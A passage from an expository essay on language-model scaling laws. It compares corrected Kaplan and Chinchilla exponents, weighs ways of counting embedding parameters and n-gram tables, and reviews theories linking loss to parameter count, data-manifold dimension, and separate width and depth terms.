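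| Set-up, with each change added to the ones above | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimiser tuned for each model size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

OpenWebText2 resembles the text used in 2020, and RefinedWeb is a much larger collection of web pages.

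Counting the output layer has the largest effect. The models in this study keep the input table and the output matrix separate, and Porian and colleagues counted only the output matrix. Their correction therefore adds only operations that the 2020 measure had missed.

Porian and colleagues next changed the warmup, the early part of a run in which the learning rate rises to its peak. In Kaplan's 2020 runs, it always took 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters should finish training after 200 million tokens, about an eighth of the way through that warmup. Small models therefore had to train for longer than they otherwise needed to. This inflated the estimate of the best amount of data at small compute budgets, so the best amount of data seemed to grow too slowly with compute and the best model size too fast. Porian and colleagues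 instead warmed up each model for as many tokens as it had parameters.

The batch size caused a similar problem. With 524,288 tokens per step, the same small model would take fewer than 400 steps. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and the setting that controls how long the optimiser averages over past gradients for each model size. After tuning, the exponent was close to 0.50 even though the learning rate stayed constant after warmup. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run had moved the exponent by only 0.03. Decay does lower the loss, as Hoffmann and colleagues said, but it explains little of the disagreement over allocation.

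### How much is due to counting?

Both groups conclude that the exponent is about 0.5, but they differ on how much tuning matters. Pearce and Song attribute the disagreement with Chinchilla mainly to how parameters are counted and treat everything else as minor. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, counting the output layer accounts for only 38% to 48% of the total fall in the exponent, and warmup and tuning account for most of the rest.

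The two groups differ partly because they set out to explain different figures. Pearce and Song tried to explain 0.73, from which the batch-size adjustment had already removed some of the error, while Porian and colleagues tried to explain 0.88. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but went back to the 2020 warmup and parameter counting, they got 0.717. The 2020 adjustment therefore seems to have had roughly the same effect as tuning. It does not account for warmup, which Pearce and Song did not consider.

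The two papers' measurements of the learning rate's effect agree more closely than their conclusions do. Pearce and Song got an exponent of 0.58 with one learning rate for all five models and 0.49 with the best rate for each. That change of 0.09 is at least as large as the one Porian and colleagues got from tuning, and it looks minor only next to the 0.25 change that Pearce and Song got from switching parameter counts.

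Porian and colleagues may have understated the effect of parameter counting in the original study because their smallest model had 5 million parameters. The 2020 models went down to 768 parameters, where embeddings make up most of the total, and Pearce and Song's simulation covers that range. But Porian and colleagues used about a thousand times more compute in their experiments than Pearce and Song did, and observed the effect of warmup directly, so counting seems unlikely to have been the only important cause.

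### All the weights, or operations per token?

Pearce and Song advise researchers to report total parameters and total compute. They argue that embeddings learn structure in language, such as how the meanings of words relate, and so belong in any count of a model's capacity. Their scaling results do not establish this. Their total includes one vocabulary matrix, which has as many weights as the output layer multiplies for each token. Counting it could therefore improve the fit because embeddings add capacity or because the output layer uses compute.

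The Chinese company DeepSeek went the other way in an early scaling study. It replaced N with M, the number of training operations per token, including attention's comparisons between positions but leaving out the vocabulary. The survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the fitted rules as

M = 0.1715 × C^0.5243 and D = 5.8316 × C^0.4757.

The constants multiply to 1 and the exponents add up to 1, so M × D is exactly C. The measure is attractive because it needs no approximation like 6ND.

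DeepSeek's exponent of 0.52 is slight evidence against the view that leaving out embeddings inflates the result. Its budgets ran from 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, for which the best models have very roughly 20 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Over that range, Pearce and Song's formula gives an exponent that falls from about 0.75 to 0.53. One possible reason for DeepSeek's lower figure is that attention's comparisons, like the output layer, take a larger share of the computation in narrow models, so including them would offset some of what the measure leaves out. Another possible reason is that DeepSeek tuned its batch size and learning rate to the budget.

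The training data may also matter. DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of that text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the data.

Operations are the safer measure for comparing budgets, provided they include the output layer. The choice makes little difference for ordinary large models. Chinchilla's vocabulary matrix, for example, has 262 million weights (32,000 × 8,192), which is 0.4% of the model. But some recent models have lookup tables that hold nearly half of their weights, and the two measures diverge for these models at any size.

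### Do larger embedding tables lower the loss?

The simplest way to add embedding parameters is to enlarge the vocabulary, but this also makes tokens longer. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so loss per token can't be compared across vocabulary sizes. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) corrected for this and found that the best vocabulary size depends on the compute budget. A larger vocabulary increases the compute the output layer needs, and past some point that compute is better used elsewhere.

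In *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) kept the usual tokens but added input tables indexed by the last two and the last three tokens. These short sequences, called n-grams, are far too numerous for each to have its own row, so a simple formula assigns each n-gram to one of a fixed number of rows, and some share a row. The model adds that row to the token's vector. The output layer is unchanged, so the losses can be compared directly.

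With 12.8 million rows, a model of 400 million parameters matched the loss of an ordinary model with a billion. Each roughly tenfold increase in rows lowered the loss by about the same amount. For a billion-parameter model, the gain was 0.12 nats after 400 billion tokens and 0.14 after a trillion. Enlarging the output vocabulary helped less reliably. In experiments on an artificial language, predicting three characters at once instead of one helped a model with 85 million parameters but hurt one with 2.4 million.

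So embedding parameters can lower the loss, and the 2020 idea that they hardly matter does not hold for tables like these. Each embedding weight helps much less than an ordinary one, though. At a width of 1,024, a table with 12.8 million rows holds 13 billion weights, and here it helped about as much as 600 million ordinary ones. Large tables are still attractive because a token reads only a few rows, whatever the table's size. *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025) uses this property and stores learned n-gram vectors outside the accelerator, so the table can grow while the operations needed to run the model stay fixed. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) also studies n-gram tables as a way to add capacity with almost no extra computation.

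A harder test is to compare a table with a mixture of experts, which also adds weights with little extra computation. Designers can add experts (alternative feed-forward networks) while each token still passes through only a few of them. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at DeepSeek and Peking University held both total parameters and operations per token fixed and moved weights from experts to an n-gram table called Engram. With 9.9 billion parameters, the loss was 1.725 nats with experts alone and 1.711 with about a fifth of the inactive weights in the table. Moving much more than that made the loss rise again. They suggest that the early layers no longer have to recognise names and stock phrases when the table does it, but that the table cannot replace computation that depends on context.

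Making the table larger also helped, though not by much. Going from a 5.7-billion-parameter table to an 18.5-billion one lowered the loss from 1.622 to 1.610, in models with the same operations per token. (Cheng and colleagues' parameter totals include Engram's tables but leave out the ordinary vocabulary embeddings and the output layer, which is yet another way of counting.)

In *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan found that n-gram tables did better than the same number of extra expert weights only when the model already had many experts and the tables held no more than about half of all parameters. Wider models gained more from the tables, but the advantage shrank in models with more than 20 of the team's layers, which correspond to 40 ordinary ones. The team then trained a model of 68.5 billion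 parameters, 31.4 billion of them in n-gram tables. Its training loss stayed below that of a model of equal size with experts in place of the tables.

*Beyond N-gram* (2026) also reports that gains from larger tables often fade quickly, and proposes a design that keeps improving for longer. *The COUNT* (2026) describes a model that uses a table without learned weights, looking up how often n-grams occurred in a body of text. This table adds nothing to the parameter count, yet ordinary transformers needed 46% to 89% more compute to reach the same loss.

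*Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (Kocur, 2026) estimates how many ordinary parameters each parameter in an n-gram table is worth. Kocur, an independent researcher, trained models of 16 to 349 million parameters on Polish texts printed before 1918, with and without tables about as large as the rest of the model. For each model with a table, he calculated how large a model without one would have to be to reach the same loss. At 16 million parameters, it would have to be 1.34 times as large, so each table parameter replaced 0.31 ordinary ones. At 349 million, it would have to be 1.16 times as large, so each table parameter replaced 0.14.

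Much larger tables did worse per parameter. Adding one to a 47-million-parameter model brought it to 1.07 billion parameters, but its loss was still higher than that of a plain 107-million-parameter model. Each added parameter was worth only 0.03 of an ordinary one.

Kocur also tuned the learning rate separately for models with and without tables. At 47 million parameters this reduced the table's advantage by about a third, so studies that train both with the same settings may overstate the gains. His own figures come from short training runs on a single text dataset, and other data could change how much a table parameter is worth relative to other parameters. Even so, for these n-gram tables it is wrong to give embedding parameters no weight, as the 2020 count does, or the same weight as other parameters, as a total count does.

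## The view that parameter count is what matters

The 2020 results support the view that, given enough data and training, a transformer's loss depends on the number of weights in its layers (N) and hardly at all on how those weights are arranged. On this view, N is the only property of the network itself that matters much, though data and compute matter too. Kaplan and colleagues name parameters, data and compute together as the components of scale.

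"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" goes further and suggests that "big models may be more important than big data." That idea rested on the paper's rule for how model size should grow with compute, and the corrected exponent of about 0.5 removes that support. The claim about architecture does not depend on this rule.

### The 2020 shape sweep

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of weights matters by changing one feature of the network at a time while holding N fixed. The number of attention heads was the simplest to vary, because heads only divide the same matrices into more or fewer parts. When they varied depth, they also changed the width to keep 12ℓm² the same. They also made the feed-forward network larger or smaller relative to the rest of the layer, and again adjusted the width to compensate. Where the parameter counts did not match exactly, they used the power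 law in N to correct the loss.

The loss varied by only a few percent across a wide range of shapes. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had little effect. A network with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's shape, which has 48 layers of width 1,600. Parameter count has a much larger effect. The law for N predicts that the loss falls by 46%, from 4.31 to 2.31 nats, between a two-layer network of width 128 and one the size of GPT-2.

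A comparison with recurrent transformers also supports this view. These models use the same weights in several layers, so they do more computation per parameter. They did slightly better than ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse at equal compute. Reusing weights therefore helped a little, but less than using the extra computation for new weights.

Kaplan and colleagues mention one possible reason depth might not matter. Other researchers had suggested that deep image networks behave like collections of shallower ones. If transformers do too, trading layers for width should have little effect.

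Kaplan and colleagues compare their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. The same equation works for helium and nitrogen, although their particles differ in mass and structure. Parameter count (N), dataset size (D) and loss correspond to the bulk properties of the gas, while the number of heads or layers corresponds to microscopic detail that makes almost no difference. But physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of particles, and can use the derivation to work out when the law will fail, for instance in a very dense gas. Kaplan and colleagues had no such derivation, so their analogy restates what they found by varying model shape and can't be used to predict the shapes at which N is no longer enough.

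### Parameters as a way of dividing up the data

Kaplan and Utkarsh Sharma circulated an explanation in 2020 and published it in 2022 as *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*. It starts from the idea that data with thousands of numbers per example may vary in far fewer independent ways. The surface of a sphere, for example, sits in three-dimensional space, but two coordinates are enough to locate a point on it. A manifold is a surface of this kind with any number of dimensions, and its intrinsic dimension d is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point. Sharma and Kaplan suppose that a trained network maps its inputs onto a manifold that keeps only what the task requires, then uses its parameters to approximate the right answer separately in each small region.

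The exponent follows from counting the regions. A d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 divides into s^−d smaller cubes with sides of length s. If each smaller cube needs a fixed number of parameters, N is proportional to s^−d, so s is proportional to N^(−1/d).

Suppose the network gives a single constant answer within each small cube. If the true function does not change too abruptly, the error is proportional to s, and the squared error to s², which is N^(−2/d). A sloping, linear answer does better. For a smooth function, the remaining error comes from curvature and is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, compute functions made of linear pieces. For them,

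L − E ∝ N^(−4/d), so α ≈ 4/d.

The same exponent applies to cross-entropy, because small errors in the predicted probabilities raise the loss above E in proportion to their square.

If the data has dimension d = 4, sixteen times as many parameters halve the side of each region and cut the excess loss by a factor of 16. If d = 40, halving the side takes 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as many parameters. High-dimensional data therefore gives a small exponent. It also makes the power law hold over a wide range of parameter counts, since a modest change in resolution takes an enormous change in N.

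Sharma and Kaplan argue that N should determine a network's effective capacity, and that architecture should affect the exponent only by changing d. A deep ReLU network can produce far more linear pieces than it has parameters, which seems to favour depth, but it cannot adjust those pieces independently because it has only N parameters to set. Sharma and Kaplan do not prove that N determines effective capacity, and they call their theory conjectural.

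### How well the theory fits

To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan needed to measure d separately from α. For each vector in a trained network's last hidden layer, they compared the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. When d is large, the second neighbour is rarely much farther away than the first. The share of points whose second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first should be μ^−d, which gives an estimate of d. The method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates d beyond that.

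They first trained "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. 4/α followed d closely. With 12 inputs, 4/α was 10.0 and d was 10.5, and with 19 inputs, they were 13.3 and 13.7. For image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 4/α was 17.8 and d was 17.0. These models overfitted somewhat, though, and 4/α was only 14.2 when calculated from the training loss.

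Shape mattered even in the student experiments. The students had two, three or four layers, and with more than five inputs the two-layer ones did best. Sharma and Kaplan fitted the exponent only to networks that were among the best at their size, so the clean relation between loss and N holds for well-chosen shapes.

Language models fit α = 4/d less well. The 2020 exponent of 0.076 implies that d is about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a d above 90 in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. Their theory had allowed for d to be larger than 4/α. If a function of nine inputs is the sum of one function of three inputs and another of the other six, a network can learn the two separately, and only the six-dimensional part limits the exponent. When they tried such a case, 4/α was 5.8 and d was 7.9. So 4/d is only a lower limit for α. Language models satisfy it, since 0.076 is more than 4/90,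 or 0.044, but so would almost any larger exponent. Sharma and Kaplan wrote that equality would have been more exciting. They also found that d was only about 7 within a single passage of text, so a single value of d may not describe the data.

The theory requires a fit that includes E, and this makes the mismatch worse. The refitted Chinchilla exponent for N, 0.348, would imply a d of about 11.5. With d above 90, 4/d is too low by a factor of at least 7.8.

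Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, proved a version of the theory for transformers that learn a function on a manifold. Their exponents are

α_N = 2β/d and α_D = 2β/(2β + d),

where β, at most 1, measures how smooth the function is. With β = 1, the exponent for N is 2/d, the same as for constant answers in the derivation above, because they assume less smoothness than Sharma and Kaplan do.

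Havrilla and Liao trained language models with 125 million parameters on three datasets and predicted the exponent for data to within 0.02. This is good but not exact, since the exponents are small (Kaplan's for data was 0.095). Their predictions of the exponent for parameter count, N, which they checked on GPT-2 and Pythia models, were less accurate. In their proof, the number of transformer layers depends only on the data's intrinsic dimension, d, and greater accuracy comes largely from adding attention heads. So although their formula uses N, the result can still depend on where the parameters are added.

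In both versions, the exponent depends on the data through d, the dimension of the data manifold, and the parameter count N determines how far along the curve a model gets. Other theories derive exponents directly from the statistics of text, without assuming a manifold.

### What a few percent of loss is worth

The shape sweep looks different when the loss is converted into parameters. Under the 2020 law, two models with losses L₁ and L₂ differ in effective size by

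N₂/N₁ = (L₁/L₂)^(1/0.076) ≈ (L₁/L₂)^13.2.

| Difference in loss | Equivalent difference in parameters |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.14 times |
| 2% | 1.30 times |
| 3% | 1.48 times |
| 5% | 1.90 times |

If the 6-layer network's loss was a full 3% higher, it would need about 2.2 billion parameters to match what GPT-2's shape achieves with 1.47 billion. Loss falls so slowly as parameters are added that a difference of a few percent in loss corresponds to a large difference in parameter count.

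The difference is even larger under the Chinchilla loss formula. At this size, the formula's parameter-count term is about 0.31 nats, and 3% of the total loss is 0.07 nats. Making up 0.07 nats takes about 1.8 times the parameters, though this is a rough figure because the two studies used different text.

The sweep was also too noisy to rule out smaller effects. Loss varied by 0.02 nats between random seeds, which at GPT-2's size is as large as the improvement from adding 12% more parameters. Kaplan and colleagues set the learning rate with a rule that depended only on N, though they suspected that the best rate also depends on width. Some of the differences between shapes, or their absence, may therefore come from learning-rate tuning.

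Defenders of this view can fairly reply that 6 layers of width 4,288 is an extreme shape, and that a factor of 1.5 is small beside the nearly 4,000-fold range in N between the two-layer network and GPT-2. That is a good answer for forecasting the loss of a much larger model, provided the penalty for a bad shape stays the same as models grow, which later shape sweeps test. But for an engineer choosing between two designs of equal cost, a shape that wastes a third of the parameters is a poor choice.

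### Other architectures

The parameter count, N, is a poor guide to loss when the architecture changes. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, while a transformer's attention can access any earlier token in the context. Kaplan and colleagues trained both on the same text. At equal N, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but predicted later ones less well.

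Sharma and Kaplan took the LSTM results to mean that the two architectures differ by a constant factor and have nearly the same exponent, as their theory would suggest. Newer experiments cast doubt on this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a remaining loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats.

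The models were small, and the LSTMs had a single layer, which worked better than two. The study also measured loss against compute, so it does not directly give an exponent for N. Still, a gap that widens this quickly is hard to explain by a constant factor. The manifold theory could explain the gap if LSTMs map text onto a manifold with a larger d, but Sharma and Kaplan left comparing d across architectures to future work.

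Among transformers, the same study supports the 2020 view. Gundlach and colleagues undid four changes designers had made since 2017, to the activation function, normalisation, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule. The older design needed more compute, but its exponent was almost the same.

### Predicting performance on tasks

A broader challenge comes from *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which collected 92 open models released by different organisations from 2019 to 2024. The models had 11 million to 110 billion parameters, including embeddings. All were transformers with no further training after the initial run, and none was a mixture of experts. The team recorded each model's design and the kinds of text it was trained on. Because many developers do not document their data fully, the team also had the models generate text freely and used its features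 as a stand-in for those of the training data.

They then trained decision-tree programs to predict each model's score on 12 benchmarks. One version used only N and D, and another could add whichever other features helped. For comparison, they also calculated the error from always guessing the median score. These are some of the average errors on models left out of the fitting, in percentage points:

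| Benchmark | Median guess | N and D | N, D and other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with five worked examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The extra features reduced the error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. Most of the influential features described the data or were related to scale. Models with more than about 20% to 25% code in their training text did better at programming but worse on ordinary language. When Liu and colleagues trained their own 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures, the results largely agreed with this pattern. Design choices such as the type of normalisation had smaller effects.

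Width was among the features that improved predictions for MMLU with worked examples and for ARC Challenge, a science test, while depth was not selected for any benchmark. This is only weak evidence that width matters separately from parameter count, since wider models also tend to have more parameters and the released models differ in many other ways.

Defenders of N can fairly reply that the study concerns scores on tasks, while the 2020 law concerns loss on a given kind of text. Two models with the same loss can differ in how well they write programs, especially if one has seen more code. Finding that the choice of data affects task scores does not contradict a law that holds that choice fixed. On MMLU, predicting scores from N and D alone cut the error by over two thirds compared with guessing the median, and adding every other factor cut it only a little more. This does not show that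 parameter count matters more than data, because the prediction used both.

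## The view that width and depth act separately

A wider transformer has longer vectors to carry information, and a deeper one has more layers to process it. In papers from 2025 and 2026, a group around Yizhou Liu at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that width and depth each lower the loss in their own way. On this view, parameter count predicts loss only because designers usually increase both together. The size term in the Chinchilla form, A/N^α, then stands in for the sum of a width term, c_m/m, and a depth term, c_ℓ/ℓ, where m is the width, ℓ is the depth, and c_m and c_ℓ are constants that depend on the data and the details of the architecture.

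### Width and overlapping features

A language model has to represent far more things than its vectors have dimensions. It has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens, and more abstract features such as whether a passage is in French, using a vector of at most a few thousand numbers. If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, a vector of length m could hold only m features. A network can store more by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. This causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

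Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this price in a toy model adapted from one that Anthropic published in 2022. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Feature i is present with probability p_i and then has a random value between 0 and 2. Otherwise its value is zero. A matrix W compresses the list into m numbers, and the same matrix, with a bias b and a ReLU, tries to recover the original:

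h = Wᵀx, y = ReLU(Wh + b).

Row i of W is the direction that represents feature i. The loss is the average squared difference between y and x. The model has no transformer layers and does not predict tokens, so its loss comes only from fitting many features into few dimensions.

The team controlled superposition with weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights a little at each training step. Positive weight decay led to weak superposition, in which the network represents the most frequent features in nearly perpendicular directions and drops the rest. A dropped feature adds its whole squared value to the loss whenever it occurs, so the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. If frequency falls with rank i as i^(−s), with s above 1, the features beyond rank m have a total frequency of roughly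 m^(−(s−1)). With s = 1.5, doubling the width removes 29% of the loss.

Negative weight decay instead pushes each row of W towards length 1, which leads to strong superposition. Every feature now has a direction, and the loss comes from interference between features. When feature j is present with value x_j, the readout for feature i gains an unwanted term, x_j(W_i · W_j). This adds to the loss in proportion to the squared overlap, (W_i · W_j)².

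Two random vectors of length 1 in m dimensions have a squared overlap of 1/m on average. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's m coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square is 1/m on average. In 1,000 dimensions, the mean squared overlap is 0.001 and a typical overlap is about 0.03, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees.

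Training cannot improve much on this average when there are many more features than dimensions. For ν vectors of length 1, the mean squared overlap is at least

(ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)),

a limit known as the Welch bound. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 1,600 dimensions, the bound is 0.000605, compared with 0.000625 for random directions. The loss from interference should therefore fall as 1/m, however common or rare the individual features are.

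The experiments mostly agreed. With 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, the exponent under strong superposition was 1.01 when feature frequency fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 when it fell as a power law and 0.89 when it fell linearly. The results differed when the power law was very steep. Only about m²/2 directions can all be nearly perpendicular, so the rarest features are crowded together, and their share of the loss then depends on how rare they are. The measured exponent was close to the larger of 1 and 2(s − 1), so it departs from 1 once s exceeds 1.5. The team did not derive this rule from theory.

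### Width in open language models

To compare the toy model with real ones, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature whose direction is the corresponding row of the output matrix. They examined four open model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No row had a length near zero, so the models represent every token, as in strong superposition. Token frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent near 1, within the range where the toy model gives 1/m. The mean squared overlap between rows also fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were too noisy to fit a line.

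They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted a single power law in width to all the results, with a separate constant for each pairing of model family and text collection. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04.

This exponent is close to 1, but it is weak evidence that width is responsible. Wider models in these families are also deeper, so the fitted exponent includes any effect of depth. A law in parameter count, N, would give almost the same result. In the Chinchilla models, N grows as about m^2.52, so a loss that depended only on N, with an exponent of 0.35, would appear to fall as m^−0.88. Liu and colleagues present this figure as further support for their theory, but it also means that their measurement cannot distinguish the theory from a pure law in N. They acknowledge that depth rises with width in these models, and suggest that the exponent stays near 1 because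 the part of the loss due to depth falls at a similar rate.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also objects that the measurements describe the output matrix and do not identify what determines the loss in the rest of the network. A stronger test would change the width or the frequencies of the features and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

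### Three ways to use layers

In their 2026 paper on depth, Liu and colleagues consider three ways a transformer could use its layers. The most familiar is composition, in which each layer builds more abstract features from those of the layer before, moving from grammar to meaning to reasoning, for example. How much depth helps would then depend heavily on the structure of the data. The second is smooth dynamics, in which the layers take small steps along a smooth path from input to answer, much as a computer simulates an orbit in short intervals. More layers would allow shorter steps and a closer approximation. The third is ensemble averaging, in which many layers estimate the same correction, each with its own error, and the errors partly cancel.

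They looked for signs of each in Pythia models, using about 2 million tokens of web text. For every token, they measured the angle by which each layer turned the vector. In the 24-layer model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, while most of the middle layers each turned it by about 26 degrees.

If layers worked by composition, easy tokens should need fewer of them and stop changing early. Only 0.4% of tokens stopped early, and the ones the team checked were the first tokens of documents. A deeper model should also have the same early layers as a shallower one and add new kinds of processing after them. Instead, the average angle in the middle layers shrank roughly as 1/ℓ from the shallower to the deeper Pythia models, as if deeper models divided similar work into smaller pieces. The team found broadly the same pattern in Qwen2.5 and OPT,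 though OPT's last layer turned the vector less.

Smaller updates in deeper models are consistent with both smooth dynamics and averaging. If the dynamics were smooth, however, each update should point in nearly the same direction as the one before. The angles between successive updates in Pythia were large, which favours averaging.

Smooth dynamics and averaging also predict different exponents. Along a smooth path, each of ℓ steps has length 1/ℓ and an error proportional to 1/ℓ². If the errors are independent, their total grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it scales as √ℓ/ℓ², or ℓ^(−3/2). Near the best answer, the extra loss is proportional to the square of the total error, so it falls as ℓ^(−3). Under averaging, each layer contributes an independent error proportional to 1/ℓ. The total error scales as √ℓ/ℓ, or ℓ^(−1/2), so the extra loss falls as 1/ℓ.

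The team checked these exponents in small residual networks, where each layer adds an update to a running vector, as in a transformer. They trained "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate "teacher" networks with 128 layers. When all of a teacher's layers had the same weights, which makes its path smooth, the students' exponent rose from about 1 early in training to about 3 at the end. When the teacher's layers had independent random weights, the exponent stayed near 1. In that case the students' updates, like Pythia's, were even across layers, smaller in deeper networks and nearly unrelated in direction.

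An exponent of 1 does not prove averaging, though. Students of a smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 when the target probabilities were sharply peaked, as they often are for the next word in a text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to slow, unfinished training and argue that a fully trained network would show an exponent of 3. They rely on the exponent and the angles together as evidence for averaging, but concede that another mechanism could produce both.

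Averaging is also compatible with layers doing somewhat different jobs. In one experiment, the team gave a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should lead it to predict "Seattle". They corrupted the vectors for the landmark's name, then restored single vectors from an uncorrupted run to see which ones brought the answer back. Two groups of layers mattered. The earlier group seems to retrieve facts about the landmark, and the later one seems to pick out the city. Composition could therefore occur between groups and averaging within them. If the number of groups is fixed, extra layers only make the groups larger, and the loss still falls as 1/ℓ.

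### Fitting width and depth together

Estimating both exponents requires models that vary in both dimensions. Liu and colleagues used the Chinchilla losses that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered, looked up the width and depth of each model, and fitted

L = c_m/m^α_m + c_ℓ/ℓ^α_ℓ + c_D/D^α_D + E

to 203 runs. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The formula's average error was only 0.4%, and it was no larger on runs the team held back from the fit.

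The depth exponent is much less certain than the width exponent. Its estimate is 1.2, with a two-standard-error range of 0.6 to 1.8. That range rules out the value of 3 expected from smooth dynamics, but it is too wide to test closely whether the true value is 1. Replacing ℓ with ℓ − 2, to leave out the unusual first and last layers, gave 1.1 ± 0.2.

The team also refitted the formula to 200 random resamples of the runs and got a depth exponent of 1.01 ± 0.02. Resampling should give roughly the same uncertainty as the original fit, but this uncertainty is fifteen times smaller, so one of the two calculations is probably wrong. For instance, the resampled fits may have stopped close to their starting values because the data constrain the depth exponent so weakly.

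The exponents also depend on which runs are included. Liu and colleagues left out the 40 runs with the highest losses, most of them short ones that did not follow the same power laws. They chose 40 by looking at how the standard errors changed. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) left out only the 10 runs with the least data and got exponents of 0.87 ± 0.06 for width and 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth. That width exponent is about two standard errors below 1.

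### How a law in N follows

If both exponents are exactly 1, there is a single best shape for any parameter count. With N = 12m²ℓ held fixed, making a network 1% wider means making it about 2% shallower. The width term falls by 1% of its value and the depth term rises by 2% of its value. At the best shape these changes cancel, so

c_m/m = 2c_ℓ/ℓ, or m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ).

The best ratio of width to depth therefore does not depend on N, and at this ratio the width term is twice the depth term. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu's summary of the group's work, puts the ratio at about 70. Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and fitted c_m = 381 and c_ℓ = 2.98, which gives a ratio of 64.

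At a fixed ratio, width and depth both grow as the cube root of N, so both terms fall as N^(−1/3). With the fitted constants, they add up to

c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ = 327/N^(1/3).

On this view, loss depends on width and depth separately, but an apparent law in N can still arise. If a laboratory keeps the ratio of width to depth fixed as it enlarges its models, the excess loss due to model size will fall as N^(−0.33), close to the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348.

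The match is a weaker test than it seems, because the predicted exponent for N depends only weakly on the exponent for depth. If the depth term falls as ℓ^(−a) and the width term as 1/m, the exponent for N at the best ratio of width to depth is a/(2a + 1). Values of a from 0.6 to 1.8 give exponents from 0.27 to 0.39. When a is not 1, the best ratio also changes with model size.

The formula offers a reason for the 2020 finding that shape hardly matters, because the loss changes slowly near the best ratio. Liu and Gore estimate that ratios from about 20 to 180 add less than 5% to the reducible loss of a model trained on the compute-optimal amount of data. (Their published constants imply slightly more, nearly 7% at either end.) For models of about the size of GPT-2, the constants give these values:

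| Depth ℓ | Width m | Ratio m/ℓ | Width term | Depth term | Sum, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 (GPT-2) | 1,600 | 33 | 0.238 | 0.062 | 0.300 |
| 31 | 1,990 | 64 | 0.191 | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| 12 | 3,200 | 267 | 0.119 | 0.248 | 0.367 |
| 6 | 4,288 | 715 | 0.089 | 0.497 | 0.586 |

Liu and Gore's formula puts the loss of GPT-2's shape within 0.012 nats of the minimum. But the six-layer network that Kaplan and colleagues trained in 2020 is well outside the flat region around that minimum. The formula predicts a loss almost 0.3 nats higher than for GPT-2's shape, while the measured gap was at most 3%, or about 0.07 nats. The two studies used different text, and Liu and Gore expect their formula to hold only for large networks, so six layers may be too few for it to apply. Still, a flat minimum does not explain why such an extreme shape had so little extra loss.

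Liu and Gore also include a law for training time, with an exponent of 1/3. They make the broader claim that data and architecture change the constants in these laws but not the exponents. In Sharma and Kaplan's manifold theory, by contrast, the exponent depends on the dimension of the data. If Liu and Gore are right, a better activation function or a different mix of text could lower the loss and change the best ratio, but the loss would fall with N at the same rate.

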